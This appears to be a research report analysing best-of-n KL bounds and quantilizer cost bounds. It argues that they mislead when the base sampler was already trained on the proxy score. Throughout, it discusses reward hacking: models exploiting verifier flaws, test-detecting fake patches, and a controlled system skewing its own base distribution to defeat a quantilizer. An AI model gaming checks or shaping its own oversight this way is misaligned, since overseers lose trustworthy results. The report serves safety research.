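# Why best-of-n KL bounds and quantilizer cost bounds depend on an untrained base distribution

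## Sampling many answers and choosing by an imperfect score

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better output from a language model without changing the model. The model produces n candidate answers, a separate procedure scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Quantilization selects less sharply, by picking at random from some top fraction of what the model would produce. Mathematical bounds on both methods support the argument that a given amount of selection puts only mild pressure on a flawed score. Both bounds are relative to a starting distribution, and how much reassurance they give depends on how that distribution was produced.

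Software repair is a typical case. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from public code repositories. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B attempted each problem 16 times. For each problem, a second model explored the code and wrote a checklist of what a good fix should do. A third model marked each patch against the checklist without running any code. Each item had a weight of 1, 2 or 3, and a patch's score was the weighted share of items it met, so a patch with 17 points out of 20 scored 0.85. The patch with the highest score was selected.

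A patch counted as a success if it passed the benchmark's hidden tests, which the scorer never saw. Picking one of the 16 at random solved 22.6% of the problems and picking by checklist solved 40.6%. A chooser who could see the hidden tests would have reached 51.4%. So selection nearly doubled the success rate, and yet on about a fifth of the problems where a working patch was sitting in the pool, the checklist put a broken one on top. (The hidden tests are not perfect either. When a patch passed them but did badly on the checklist, an audit by GPT-5 classed 54% of the checklist's objections as substantive.)

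This method is common. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) describes sampling from a fixed generator and ranking the samples with a verifier as an effective alternative to changing the model's parameters.

### Why hard selection finds the errors

A broken patch can win even when nobody is trying to fool the checklist. Each candidate's score is its real quality plus an error, so the highest score can come from high quality or a large positive error. As the number of candidates grows, the winner sits further out in the tail of the scores. The outcome then depends on which kind of answer produces the most extreme scores, which may not be the kind that scores better on average.

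Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this as a race between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of score follow a bell curve. Right answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A right answer then outscores a wrong one about 71% of the time, so the score is informative. With eight of each in the pool, the best right answer averages 2.42 and the best wrong answer 2.14. With a thousand of each the order flips, to 4.24 against 4.86. In the limit of large n the chance of selecting a right answer goes to zero whenever the wrong answers have the wider spread. Yano and colleagues also give a formula for where the turn comes,

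$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right),$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. They offer it as a leading-order estimate, and it is a rough one: for the numbers above it gives about 7, while the two averages actually cross at a little over fifty candidates.

Measurements show the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences) in place of human judgement and trained proxy reward models on its labels. As they optimized harder against a proxy, the gold score rose and then fell. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern for accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, as the number of candidates grows. The decline is usually called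 reward hacking, which *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes as selecting candidates with high estimated reward and low true quality.

How soon the decline begins depends on the scorer. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found that reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could choose worse as the pool grew. They observe that one wrongly high score on a bad candidate can spoil the selection. Unit tests have the same weakness, since an incorrect program can pass an incomplete set of them. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) penalized such programs and found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computing time carried no penalty.

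### The terms

We illustrate the terms with a toy model that can write exactly 1,000 different patches for a bug, each with probability 0.1%.

The *proxy score* is the number that the system can compute and uses for selection or training. It may come from a checklist, a reward model, a set of tests or a learned model of the world, and it can differ from what people want. For example, a patch may score 0.9 and still fail. *Cost* is harm or error that the proxy score does not reflect, and it is never negative. If one of the 1,000 patches quietly deletes customer records and has a cost of 1, and the others have a cost of 0, then a random draw has an expected cost of 0.001.

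The *base distribution* is the distribution that candidates are drawn from before any selection. Here it is uniform over 1,000 patches. *Best-of-n* draws n independent candidates from it and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With n = 16, it selects the top-scoring patch of the 1,000 whenever that patch is among the 16 draws. This happens 1.59% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a single draw.

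A *q-quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, draws at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by proxy score. With q = 0.1, the toy system picks evenly among the 100 best-scoring patches, so each has a probability of 1%. The fraction q measures probability, not the number of patches, so if the model wrote the highest-scoring patch a tenth of the time, that patch would fill the top tenth alone. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal with a heap of apples. If only one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is very likely safe, whereas the hardest possible selection might leave only bad ones.

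Two numbers describe how far selection has moved the system from its base. The first, the *ratio cap*, is the largest factor by which any outcome's probability rises. For the 0.1-quantilizer it is 10, because each of the top 100 patches goes from 0.1% to 1%. In general, a q-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the base does (Carey 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*). For best-of-16, the top patch becomes 15.9 times as likely, and no outcome can become more than 16 times as likely.

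*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is an average where the ratio cap is a worst case. For each outcome, take the ratio of its new probability to its old one, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average over outcomes as the new distribution produces them:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{base}) = \sum_y \text{new}(y)\,\log\frac{\text{new}(y)}{\text{base}(y)}.$$

This report uses natural logarithms, so divergence is measured in nats. The 0.1-quantilizer makes every patch it can return ten times as likely as under the base distribution, so its divergence is log 10, or 2.30 nats. Replacing a fair coin with one that always lands heads gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats.

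### Two claims about limited pressure

OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law*, on the gap between proxy and true objectives, says that the KL divergence from the original distribution "measures how much optimization we have done". For best-of-n, the standard figure is log n − (n−1)/n. Many papers treated this as the exact divergence until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. The everyday safety claim follows directly: "We took only the best of 16, so the pressure on the score is at most log 16 − 15/16 = 1.84 nats."

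That is small compared with the roughly 10 nats that OpenAI could typically reach with reinforcement learning, in tasks such as summarization, before the true objective began to fall. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model itself towards higher scores. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 candidates to reach 10 nats. The comparison is loose because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, and they advise against using KL to compare amounts of optimization across methods.

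The corresponding bound for a quantilizer limits cost directly: "The risk is at most 1/q times the base risk." *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announcement of Taylor's work, gives the limit as 10 times the base distribution's expected cost for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. In the toy case the expected cost was 0.001, so the 0.1-quantilizer can raise it to at most 0.01, which happens if the record-deleting patch scores in the top hundred. Applying the bound doesn't require knowing which patch is dangerous, which makes it attractive to anyone who suspects that a score has flaws but cannot list them.

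### Whether the sampler had already trained on the score

Neither claim refers to the history of the model that supplied the candidates, including any earlier training to do well on the same score.

This can happen in current practice. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a coding agent trained from Qwen3-32B using only reinforcement learning. A patch earned a reward of 1 if it passed a selection of the project's tests and 0 otherwise, and the training included no penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Two hundred training steps raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 23% to 42%. The developers then sampled 16 attempts per problem and used a verifier to choose one, which raised the rate to 59%. *SWE-Master* (2026) lists both the single-attempt and best-of-16 results among its baselines. Applying the formula to the last step correctly gives 1.84 nats, but that figure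 doesn't include any of the change made by the two hundred training steps.

DeepSWE used related but different scores in its two stages. Training used the projects' own tests, while selection combined tests written by a language model with the judgement of a verifier trained on correct and incorrect patches. Shum and colleagues built a single reward model for both jobs. Using it to select among 32 candidates raised Qwen3-Coder-Max's score from 67.0% to 74.6% on the same benchmark. Including it in the training reward for another model added three points over training on tests alone. They evaluated the trained model on single attempts, so they did not combine the two uses, but the method would allow a developer to do so. Raghavendra and colleagues also present their checklists as a signal for both post-training and choosing patches.

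Stroebl and colleagues warn that a model trained on feedback from an imperfect verifier may learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses instead of solving the task. If that happens, answers that exploit the score's errors are common among the 16 candidates before selection.

Here $\pi_0$ denotes the *original distribution*, a sampler that has had no training on the proxy score in question, and $\pi_1$ denotes the *trained sampler*, which results from training $\pi_0$ on that score. A sampler that counts as $\pi_0$ for one score may still have been trained on a closely related one. For example, Qwen3-Coder, the other family that Raghavendra and colleagues sampled from, counts as $\pi_0$ with respect to their checklists. But Shum and colleagues name it among the models whose training relied on feedback from running tests, and the checklist scores track test results fairly closely.

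Both safety claims hold for either sampler, but only relative to the one that produced the candidates. The best of 16 draws from $\pi_1$ lies within 1.84 nats of $\pi_1$, and a 0.1-quantilizer built on $\pi_1$ has at most ten times the expected cost of $\pi_1$. If training had raised the probability of the record-deleting patch from 0.1% to 5%, the quantilizer bound would allow a probability of up to 50%. MIRI warned in its announcement that quantilization depends strongly on the choice of base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* asks, "Where do 'trusted' distributions come from?" Gao and colleagues could use their starting models, which had learned only from general text and human-written demonstrations. The divergence they reported was therefore measured from $\pi_0$ and included all of the optimization against the reward model under study. DeepSWE's 1.84 nats are measured from $\pi_1$,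 so they leave out the optimization that produced $\pi_1$.

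## The best-of-n divergence formula, its derivation and its assumptions

The figure of 1.84 nats for DeepSWE comes from setting n = 16 in log n − (n−1)/n. This expression depends only on n, not on the model, the task or the score, for reasons that can be derived with a single integral.

### Replacing scores with ranks

The derivation starts with the case where no two answers share a score and each answer is extremely improbable, so the scores are effectively continuous. An answer's *score quantile* u is the probability that a fresh draw from the base distribution scores no higher. For example, an answer with u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of the sampler's draws. Half of all draws fall below u = 0.5 and a tenth fall below u = 0.1, so the quantile of a random draw is uniform between 0 and 1. In this case, that is true of any sampler and any score, because u ranks each draw against the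 sampler's own output.

The candidate with the highest score also has the highest quantile, so best-of-n amounts to drawing n uniform numbers and keeping the largest. The largest is below u only if all n are, which for independent draws has probability $u^n$. The derivative of $u^n$, $n u^{n-1}$, is the density of the winner's quantile. A single draw has density 1 everywhere, so $n u^{n-1}$ is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile u. With n = 16, an answer at the very top becomes 16 times as likely, and an answer at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The factor equals 1 at u = 0.83, so answers in the top 17% of the sampler's output become more likely and the rest become less likely.

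KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this factor over the winners:

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u\,du.$$

Integration by parts gives the remaining integral:

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u\,du = \Big[u^n\log u\Big]_0^1 - \int_0^1 u^{n-1}\,du = -\frac{1}{n}.$$

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base distribution is log n − (n−1)/n. It would be log n if every selected sample were at the very top of the ranking, where best-of-n multiplies the base probability by n. The subtracted term, which is always less than one nat, accounts for selected samples that rank a little lower. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has a divergence of exactly log n, and OpenAI's post calls the comparison between best-of-n and taking the top of the distribution roughly correct.

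| n | log n | log n − (n−1)/n | Average quantile of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 0.800 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 | 0.941 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 3.62 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 0.999 |

Multiplying the number of candidates by ten adds about 2.3 nats to the divergence. An early experiment in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used up to 2,048 candidates per summary, for which the formula gives 6.63 nats.

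### Why the base distribution drops out

If p(y) is the probability density of answer y under the base distribution and u(y) is its quantile, then best-of-n produces y with density

$$p(y)\cdot n\,u(y)^{n-1}.$$

The divergence compares the best-of-n density with p(y), and p(y) cancels in the ratio. The ratio then depends on the answer only through its quantile, which is uniformly distributed for every sampler. The integral therefore has the same value for a model that has only been pretrained as for one already trained for months on the score used to select the best answer.

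Suppose patches sampled from the original distribution have checklist scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. After the model is trained on the checklist, the scores are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. The best of 16 patches scores 0.47 on average before training and 0.99 after, but the formula gives a divergence of 1.84 nats in both cases. Training changes the score at the 0.94 quantile but not how often the best of 16 reaches that quantile.

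*Learning to summarize from human feedback* lists a closely related advantage of best-of-n, its invariance to monotonic transformations of the score. Doubling or cubing every score, for example, leaves the winner the same. This is convenient for comparing scorers that use different scales, as the paper did with candidates drawn from a supervised baseline. But the invariance also means that a best-of-n figure carries no information about how high the sampler's scores already were.

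### An upper bound

OpenAI stated that the formula is exact if the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single outcome has positive probability. A language model's outputs are discrete text, so every output it can produce is a point mass. This is why Beirami and colleagues prove only an upper bound. They cite six works that used the formula as an equality, including OpenAI's post and the overoptimization study by Gao and colleagues. The bound holds for each prompt, and therefore also for the average over prompts.

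The error comes from answers that cover a range of quantiles. Suppose the highest-scoring answer has a probability of 10%, so it covers the quantiles from 0.9 to 1. The integral applies a factor of 3.3 at the lower end of this range and 16 at the upper end, and it counts the shift of probability toward the upper end as divergence. But the whole range is one answer, so this shift doesn't change the distribution over answers. Best-of-16 raises the answer's probability from 10% to 81.5%, so the real factor is 8.15 across the whole range.

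In general, an answer covering the quantiles from a to b wins with probability $b^n - a^n$. Its contribution to the divergence satisfies

$$(b^n-a^n)\log\frac{b^n-a^n}{b-a} \;\le\; \int_a^b n u^{n-1}\log\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du.$$

The fraction on the left is the average of $n u^{n-1}$ over the stretch. Since x log x is convex, replacing a varying factor by its average cannot raise the result. Summing the right-hand sides over all answers gives the integral from 0 to 1, which gives the bound.

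The formula can far exceed the true divergence, as in a two-outcome example from Beirami and colleagues. A model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 has the higher score. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all n draws are 0, which has probability $1/2^n$. At n = 4 the true divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. At n = 16 the true divergence is 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. The true divergence can never exceed log 2, the value it would have if best-of-n always returned 1, but the formula keeps rising with n.

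The same ceiling exists for any discrete sampler. If the top-scoring answer has probability ε, the divergence cannot exceed log(1/ε) for any n, because no answer can become more than 1/ε times as likely. This holds for the top answer because its probability cannot exceed 1. A lower-ranked answer becomes at most $n(1-\varepsilon)^{n-1}$ times as likely. That factor times ε is the probability of drawing the top answer exactly once in n attempts, which is at most 1, so the factor is at most 1/ε. The toy model from the previous section has 1,000 equally likely patches, so its ceiling is log 1,000, or 6.91 nats, and no number of candidates would bring it to the 10 nats that OpenAI could reach with reinforcement learning on its own tasks.

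### When the gap is small and when it is large

Beirami and colleagues also bound the gap between the formula and the true value. If no output has a probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n−1)δ. A sharper version replaces δ with the sum of the squared probabilities of all outputs, which is the chance that two independent draws are identical. This sharper bound is four times the expected number of matching pairs among the n candidates, so the formula is accurate when duplicates are rare.

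This condition often holds for long outputs, such as essays or large patches. If no patch has a probability above one in a million, the gap for best-of-16 is below 0.0005 nats. The bound can be much larger than the actual gap. In the toy model at n = 16, the bound is 0.48 nats, whereas a direct calculation gives a gap of about 0.00001. At n = 1,000, the toy model's true divergence is 5.87 nats, still close to the formula's 5.91. At n = 10,000, the true divergence has reached its maximum of 6.91, while the formula gives 8.21.

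From there the gap grows without limit, roughly as log(nε). The growth need not be smooth. In another example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has five possible outputs. The highest-scoring one has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. At n = 100, selection nearly always returns the best of the four common outputs, and the divergence is about 1.4 nats. It stays near that level until the pool is large enough to contain the rare output, then reaches 5.7 at n = 10,000 and approaches 9.2. The formula gives 3.6 at n = 100 and 8.2 at n = 10,000. Because it rises steadily, it doesn't show when selection finds the rare output, which is what a developer would most want to know if that output's high score is an error.

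To follow the true value more closely, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses one more piece of information, the base probability ε of the answer that won. If $s = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$ is the chance that this answer turns up at least once in n draws, the estimate is

$$s\log\frac{s}{\varepsilon} \;+\; (1-s)\left[\log n - \frac{n-1}{n} + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)\right].$$

The first term treats the winner as the top-scoring answer and computes its contribution exactly. The second applies the continuous calculation to every answer ranked below it. The expression is a proven upper bound when ε is the probability of the true top-scoring answer. In practice, a developer sees only the probability of the answer that won. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that when ε is set to that probability, the average of the expression is still an upper bound. The conjecture held in tens of thousands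 of randomly generated numerical tests, but they have not proved it.

A single estimate can also be misleading. With five outputs and n = 100, the estimator gives 1.39 in almost every run and 3.62 in the one run in a hundred that produces the rare answer. The average over many runs is almost exactly right, but someone who does only a few dozen may never see the higher value.

### The same bound for other outputs and other divergences

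Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved the bound without requiring a finite set of outputs, so it also covers continuous outputs, such as images from a diffusion model. His argument uses the data processing inequality, a standard result that passing two random quantities through the same process cannot increase the divergence between them. The divergence between the winner's quantile and the quantile of a single draw is log n − (n−1)/n. The same process turns each quantile into an answer, so the divergence between the answers is at most that amount. (Mroueh works with exponential variables instead of quantiles, but a change of variable gives the same integral.) Equality holds if the process loses no information, for which he requires infinitely many outputs, a different score for each one, and a continuous, strictly increasing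 score distribution.

The argument works for many measures of distance besides KL. One family is the Rényi divergences, which have a parameter α that sets how much weight goes to the outcomes whose probability rose the most:

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\int p^\alpha q^{1-\alpha}, \qquad D_\alpha(\text{best-of-}n\,\|\,\text{base}) \le \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\frac{n^\alpha}{\alpha(n-1)+1}.$$

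As α approaches 1, this bound becomes the KL bound. For best-of-16, it is 1.51 nats at α = 1/2, 1.84 at α = 1 and 2.11 at α = 2. As α goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the ratio cap, which is log 16 ≈ 2.77 nats.

Mroueh's bound on total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event, is easier to interpret. For best-of-16 it is 0.78. When scores are continuous, the top-ranked 17% of answers reach this bound, because selection raises the chance of an answer from that group from 17% to 95%. So a divergence of 1.84 nats is enough to make a fairly uncommon kind of answer the usual one. The bound on the reverse divergence, of the base from the best-of-n distribution, is much larger, at 12.2 nats for n = 16.

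Each of these bounds is an integral of some function of $n u^{n-1}$, so the base distribution cancels from all of them, as it does from the KL formula. A developer therefore can't detect earlier training by switching to another divergence.

### What the formula assumes

The step from "each candidate is below u" to $u^n$ assumes independent draws. If the 16 candidates are copies of one draw, selection has no effect and the divergence is zero. If instead exactly one candidate comes from each sixteenth of the ranking, the winner always comes from the top sixteenth, and the divergence is log 16, or 2.77 nats, which exceeds the 1.84-nat bound. This is the maximum as long as each candidate, taken alone, still follows the base distribution. That condition fails when later attempts use feedback on the scores of earlier ones, because those attempts come from a different distribution. The number of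 candidates then no longer limits how far the attempts can move from the base.

The derivation also assumes one fixed score, since an answer's quantile has no meaning without a single ranking. The upper bound does not need this assumption. It holds for any rule that returns one of n independent draws, even if a noisy judge scores the same answer differently each time. The returned answer can belong to a given set only if at least one draw does, so for a set with probability a under the base distribution, the chance is at most $1-(1-a)^n$. Choosing the highest fixed score, without ties, reaches this limit for every top fraction of the ranking at once, so no other rule moves the distribution further from the base.

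Miscounting the draws is a more likely mistake. If a developer gives each of three scorers its own pool of 16 draws and keeps the best of the three winners, n is 48 and the bound is 2.89 nats.

Softer selection moves the distribution less. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound for a version in which high-scoring candidates are only more likely to win:

$$\log\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,e^{-\beta R_{\max}}}.$$

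Here β sets how strongly the choice favours high scores, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible score. When β is zero, the choice is random and the bound is zero. With 16 candidates and $\beta R_{\max} = 1$, the bound is 0.90 nats. As β grows, the bound approaches log N, so the ordinary best-of-n bound is tighter when selection is nearly hard.

When answers can tie in score, the formula is no longer exact, but it is still an upper bound on the divergence. Beirami and colleagues assume that every answer has a different score, which Mroueh considers unrealistic. He assumes only that selection does not change the proportions of answers that share a score, as happens when the system breaks ties at random. Many coding scores tie constantly because a patch either passes the tests or fails them. If a quarter of a sampler's patches pass, best-of-16 returns a passing one 99% of the time, and the divergence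 is 1.32 nats with random tie-breaking. Breaking ties by a further criterion, such as choosing the shortest passing patch, in effect makes the score finer and can raise the divergence to the formula's value of 1.84 nats.

The formula applies to a single choice from a pool whose size is set in advance. Some systems instead sample until an answer reaches a threshold. If each draw reaches it with probability w, the divergence is log(1/w), regardless of how many attempts a particular run takes. Beirami and colleagues show how to estimate this divergence from the number of attempts, M, by averaging 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) over many runs. The expected value of that sum is exactly the divergence. They also analyze systems that make a new choice for each block of text, where the bound grows in proportion to the number of blocks. For ten blocks with 16 candidates each, the bound is 18.4 nats.

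### A sampler that training has concentrated

Training on a proxy score makes high-scoring answers more common. If one answer ends up with most of the probability, best-of-n changes the distribution very little, and the true divergence is far below the formula's value. The table shows this for best-of-16, assuming the remaining probability is spread thinly over lower-scoring answers.

| Probability of the top-scoring answer before selection | After best-of-16 | True divergence (nats) | Formula (nats) |
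|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| 10% | 81% | 1.76 | 1.84 |
| 50% | over 99.99% | 0.69 | 1.84 |
| 90% | almost 100% | 0.105 | 1.84 |
| 99% | almost 100% | 0.010 | 1.84 |

If a sampler already writes the answer 90% of the time, selection that returns it almost every time multiplies its probability by about 1.11, which gives a divergence of about log(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats. Suppose that this sampler is a π₁, and that the π₀ it came from wrote the answer 0.1% of the time. The divergence of the final system from π₀ is then about log 1,000, or 6.91 nats. If the answer is the record-deleting patch, the system deletes records on nearly every run, even though the divergence for the selection step alone is accurately given as about 0.1 nats.

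The win rate is the probability that the selected answer outscores a fresh draw from the base, counting a tie as half a win. It follows the same pattern. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is at most n/(n+1), or 94% for best-of-16. For the sampler at 90% it is only 55%, because the fresh draw usually matches the selected answer.

A small measured divergence can therefore be a sign of earlier optimization, but it isn't proof, because some prompts have only one sensible answer. Beirami and colleagues tested their estimator on an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma model, and the formula was loose even at around 20 candidates on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" They chose the prompts by hand, so the test shows that an easy question can produce low divergence, but not how often this happens. To tell whether earlier optimization or the question itself caused the low divergence,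 a developer would have to ask an untrained sampler the same question and see whether its answers are also concentrated.

A large measured divergence is also inconclusive. A trained sampler might exploit a flaw in the tests in 90% of its patches but write each patch differently, with new variable names and comments. Duplicates are then rare, and the formula is nearly exact. If all exploiting patches get the same top score and the system breaks ties at random, the divergence is 0.105 nats. If their scores differ slightly, it is 1.84 nats. The exploit rate rises from 90% to almost 100% in both cases, so the additional 1.73 nats measure a choice between different wordings of one exploit.

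Beirami and colleagues prove that the true divergence never exceeds the formula's value, and conclude that earlier comparisons using the formula understated how much best-of-n gains for a given divergence. They add that the bound may help risk-management teams guarantee that a deployed model "does not drift too far from a safe reference policy". If the reference is a π₁ that has already learned to exploit the score, the same bound keeps the deployed model close to a policy that exploits it.

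## The quantilizer guarantee and what it takes from the base distribution

Unlike the best-of-n formula, the quantilizer bound depends on the expected cost of the base distribution, so a base with lower expected cost gives a lower bound. The proxy score doesn't reflect that cost, so a developer has to learn it some other way.

### A proof in two lines

Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under a q-quantilizer. An action in the top fraction q has Q(a) = p(a)/q, and an action below it has Q(a) = 0. An action that straddles the cut-off gets only the probability still needed to bring the total to 1, which is less than p(a)/q. So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. Multiplying by the cost c(a), which is never negative, and summing over all actions gives the guarantee:

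$$Q(a)\le \frac{p(a)}{q}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a).$$

The left-hand sum is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right-hand sum is the base distribution's. The proof doesn't use the proxy score, so the bound holds even if the score is worthless.

The guarantee also covers actions that hand the task to something more dangerous. A common objection to agents that settle for a good enough result is that they could get one by building a ruthless maximizer. MIRI replies that a quantilizer can avoid this if such a step is very unlikely under its base distribution. If an action sampled from the base distribution builds a maximizer one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer builds one at most one time in 10,000.

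We can illustrate the choice of q with the earlier toy model, which has 1,000 equally likely patches and an expected cost of 0.001. We assume the proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a patch's true value is its score minus its cost.

| q | Average proxy score | Highest possible expected cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
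| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.1 | 0.895 |
| 0.001 (always the top patch) | 1.00 | 1 | 0.00 |

Moving from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 adds 0.045 to the average score but up to 0.09 to the expected cost, so the guarantee gets worse. If k is the base's expected cost, the guaranteed value is 1 − q/2 − k/q. This is highest at q = √(2k), so the best q depends on k. Here the best q is about 0.045, which gives a guaranteed value of 0.955. If a developer chose q = 0.045 but the base's expected cost was really 0.05, the guaranteed value would be negative.

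### Why no other rule guarantees more

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in a particular sense. Suppose a developer knows only the average cost under the base distribution and that cost is never negative, and wants the system's expected cost to be at most ten times that average, whichever actions are costly. A rule that makes some actions 20 times as likely as the base distribution does would fail, because those actions could account for all of the cost. The rule must therefore have a ratio cap of at most 10.

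Under that constraint, the highest average score comes from making the top patch ten times as likely, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This happens after the top tenth of the base distribution, so the result is the 0.1-quantilizer. Other rules with the same cap of 10 can score far lower. For example, a system that returns the top patch 0.9% of the time and a random patch otherwise has an average score of about 0.505, compared with 0.95 for the quantilizer.

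In the toy model, always returning the top patch gives a ratio cap of 1,000, and the cap grows as individual outputs become less likely. Carey points out that this affects methods that pick a single action by weighing the proxy score against closeness to human demonstrations. Such a method may favour ordinary actions, but it still puts all of its probability on one of them. When the actions form a continuum, each has probability zero under the base, so the worst-case cost has no limit. The cost is also unlimited for any rule that sometimes takes an action the base never takes.

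A reader commenting on *explained simply quantilizers*, a short forum introduction to quantilizers, suggested skipping the most extreme scores, since they are the most suspicious, and sampling from, say, the 85th to the 95th percentile. This rule has the same ratio cap of 10 and therefore the same worst-case cost, but its average score in the toy model is 0.90 instead of 0.95. Another commenter expected that bad actions would usually turn up in the lower band too. Skipping the top makes sense for someone with evidence that the cost is concentrated there, but the optimality theorem assumes no such evidence.

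### The expected cost has to come from outside

Neither theorem gives any reason to think that k is small for a real sampler. Taylor suggested weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them. In MIRI's example, a system asked to cure cancer might reduce cancer deaths by increasing deaths from another illness. A person given the task would almost never do that, so a quantilizer based on human behaviour would rarely do it either, however well the plan scored.

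Carey states the requirement as a condition on demonstrations. He writes true performance as the sum of an explicit reward U, which the system can compute, and an implicit reward I, which it can't. Demonstrations are *k-adequate* if the average of I over them is at least −k. When I is never positive, −I is a cost, and k is an upper bound on its average under the base distribution. The quantilizer's true performance is then at least its average explicit reward minus k/q. Carey reasons that a good teacher may leave a requirement out of the instructions but must then show it in the demonstrations.

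A developer can try to estimate k by inspecting samples, but this works poorly for rare failures. If 1,000 draws from the base contain no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, and a 0.01-quantilizer could raise that to 30%. Showing that such a quantilizer fails at most 1% of the time would take about 30,000 draws without a failure. The inspectors would also have to recognize every failure they saw, including the kinds nobody thought to put into the score.

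These draws have to come from the distribution that the system will use. A model that imitates people only approximates them, and further training on the proxy score can raise k without changing q. Under Taylor's definition, q measures base probability and not the number of options, so a clever system gains nothing by filling the list of options with thousands of trivial variations of one dangerous action, as one commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* worried it might. But if the system being controlled also supplies the base distribution, it can give those variations any probability.

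### When every high-scoring action is costly

A quantilizer can satisfy its bound and still be useless. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 patches detect the tests and return the expected answers without fixing anything. Each has a cost of 1, and they rank as the top 50. The base's expected cost is 0.05. A 0.1-quantilizer returns one of these patches half the time, and a 0.05-quantilizer returns one every time. Their expected costs, 0.5 and 1, equal their upper bounds.

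A larger q lowers the expected cost here. With q = 0.5, the expected cost is 0.1 and the average score is 0.75. But a larger q also lets in more mediocre patches, and the developer can't tell from the scores where the fake fixes begin. If the top 500 patches were all fakes, every quantilizer with q of 0.5 or less would return a fake every time, and the developer would need a different score.

Another rule is to choose among the actions whose scores are close to the maximum. This excludes mediocre actions, but it puts no fixed limit on the factor by which an action's probability can rise above its base probability. If the base distribution produces a near-maximal answer one time in a million, the rule makes such answers a million times as likely.

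Capping the score can be more useful. If every patch scoring above 0.8 counts as equally good, the 50 fakes tie with 150 honest fixes, and a 0.1-quantilizer that breaks ties at random returns a fake 25% of the time instead of 50%. Capping helps here only because honest fixes can also reach the cap.

### When hidden benefits offset hidden harms

The guarantee requires that cost is never negative. Carey examined what happens when the implicit reward can also be positive, meaning that some actions are better than their score suggests. If it is never above some limit c, the guaranteed performance becomes

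$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[U]-\frac{k}{q}-\left(\frac{1}{q}-1\right)c.$$

The last term can be very large. Suppose that one of the 1,000 patches has a hidden harm of one million and each of the others has a hidden benefit of 1,001. The average under the base is −0.001, so the demonstrations are k-adequate with k = 0.001, the same value as in the first example. If the harmful patch scores in the top 100, the 0.1-quantilizer returns it 1% of the time and the average implicit reward is about −9,009. The average under the base is close to zero because the common benefits offset the rare harm. Quantilizing makes that harm ten times as likely without making the benefits any larger.

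If neither the benefits nor the harms are limited, numbers like these can be arbitrarily large. Carey proved that no rule that departs from the base distribution, including the quantilizer, then has any guarantee. Only copying the base keeps the average at −k. If hidden harm is limited but hidden benefit isn't, quantilizing is again not the best choice, because the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the proxy score and accepting the largest possible harm, or copying the base, whichever gives the higher figure.

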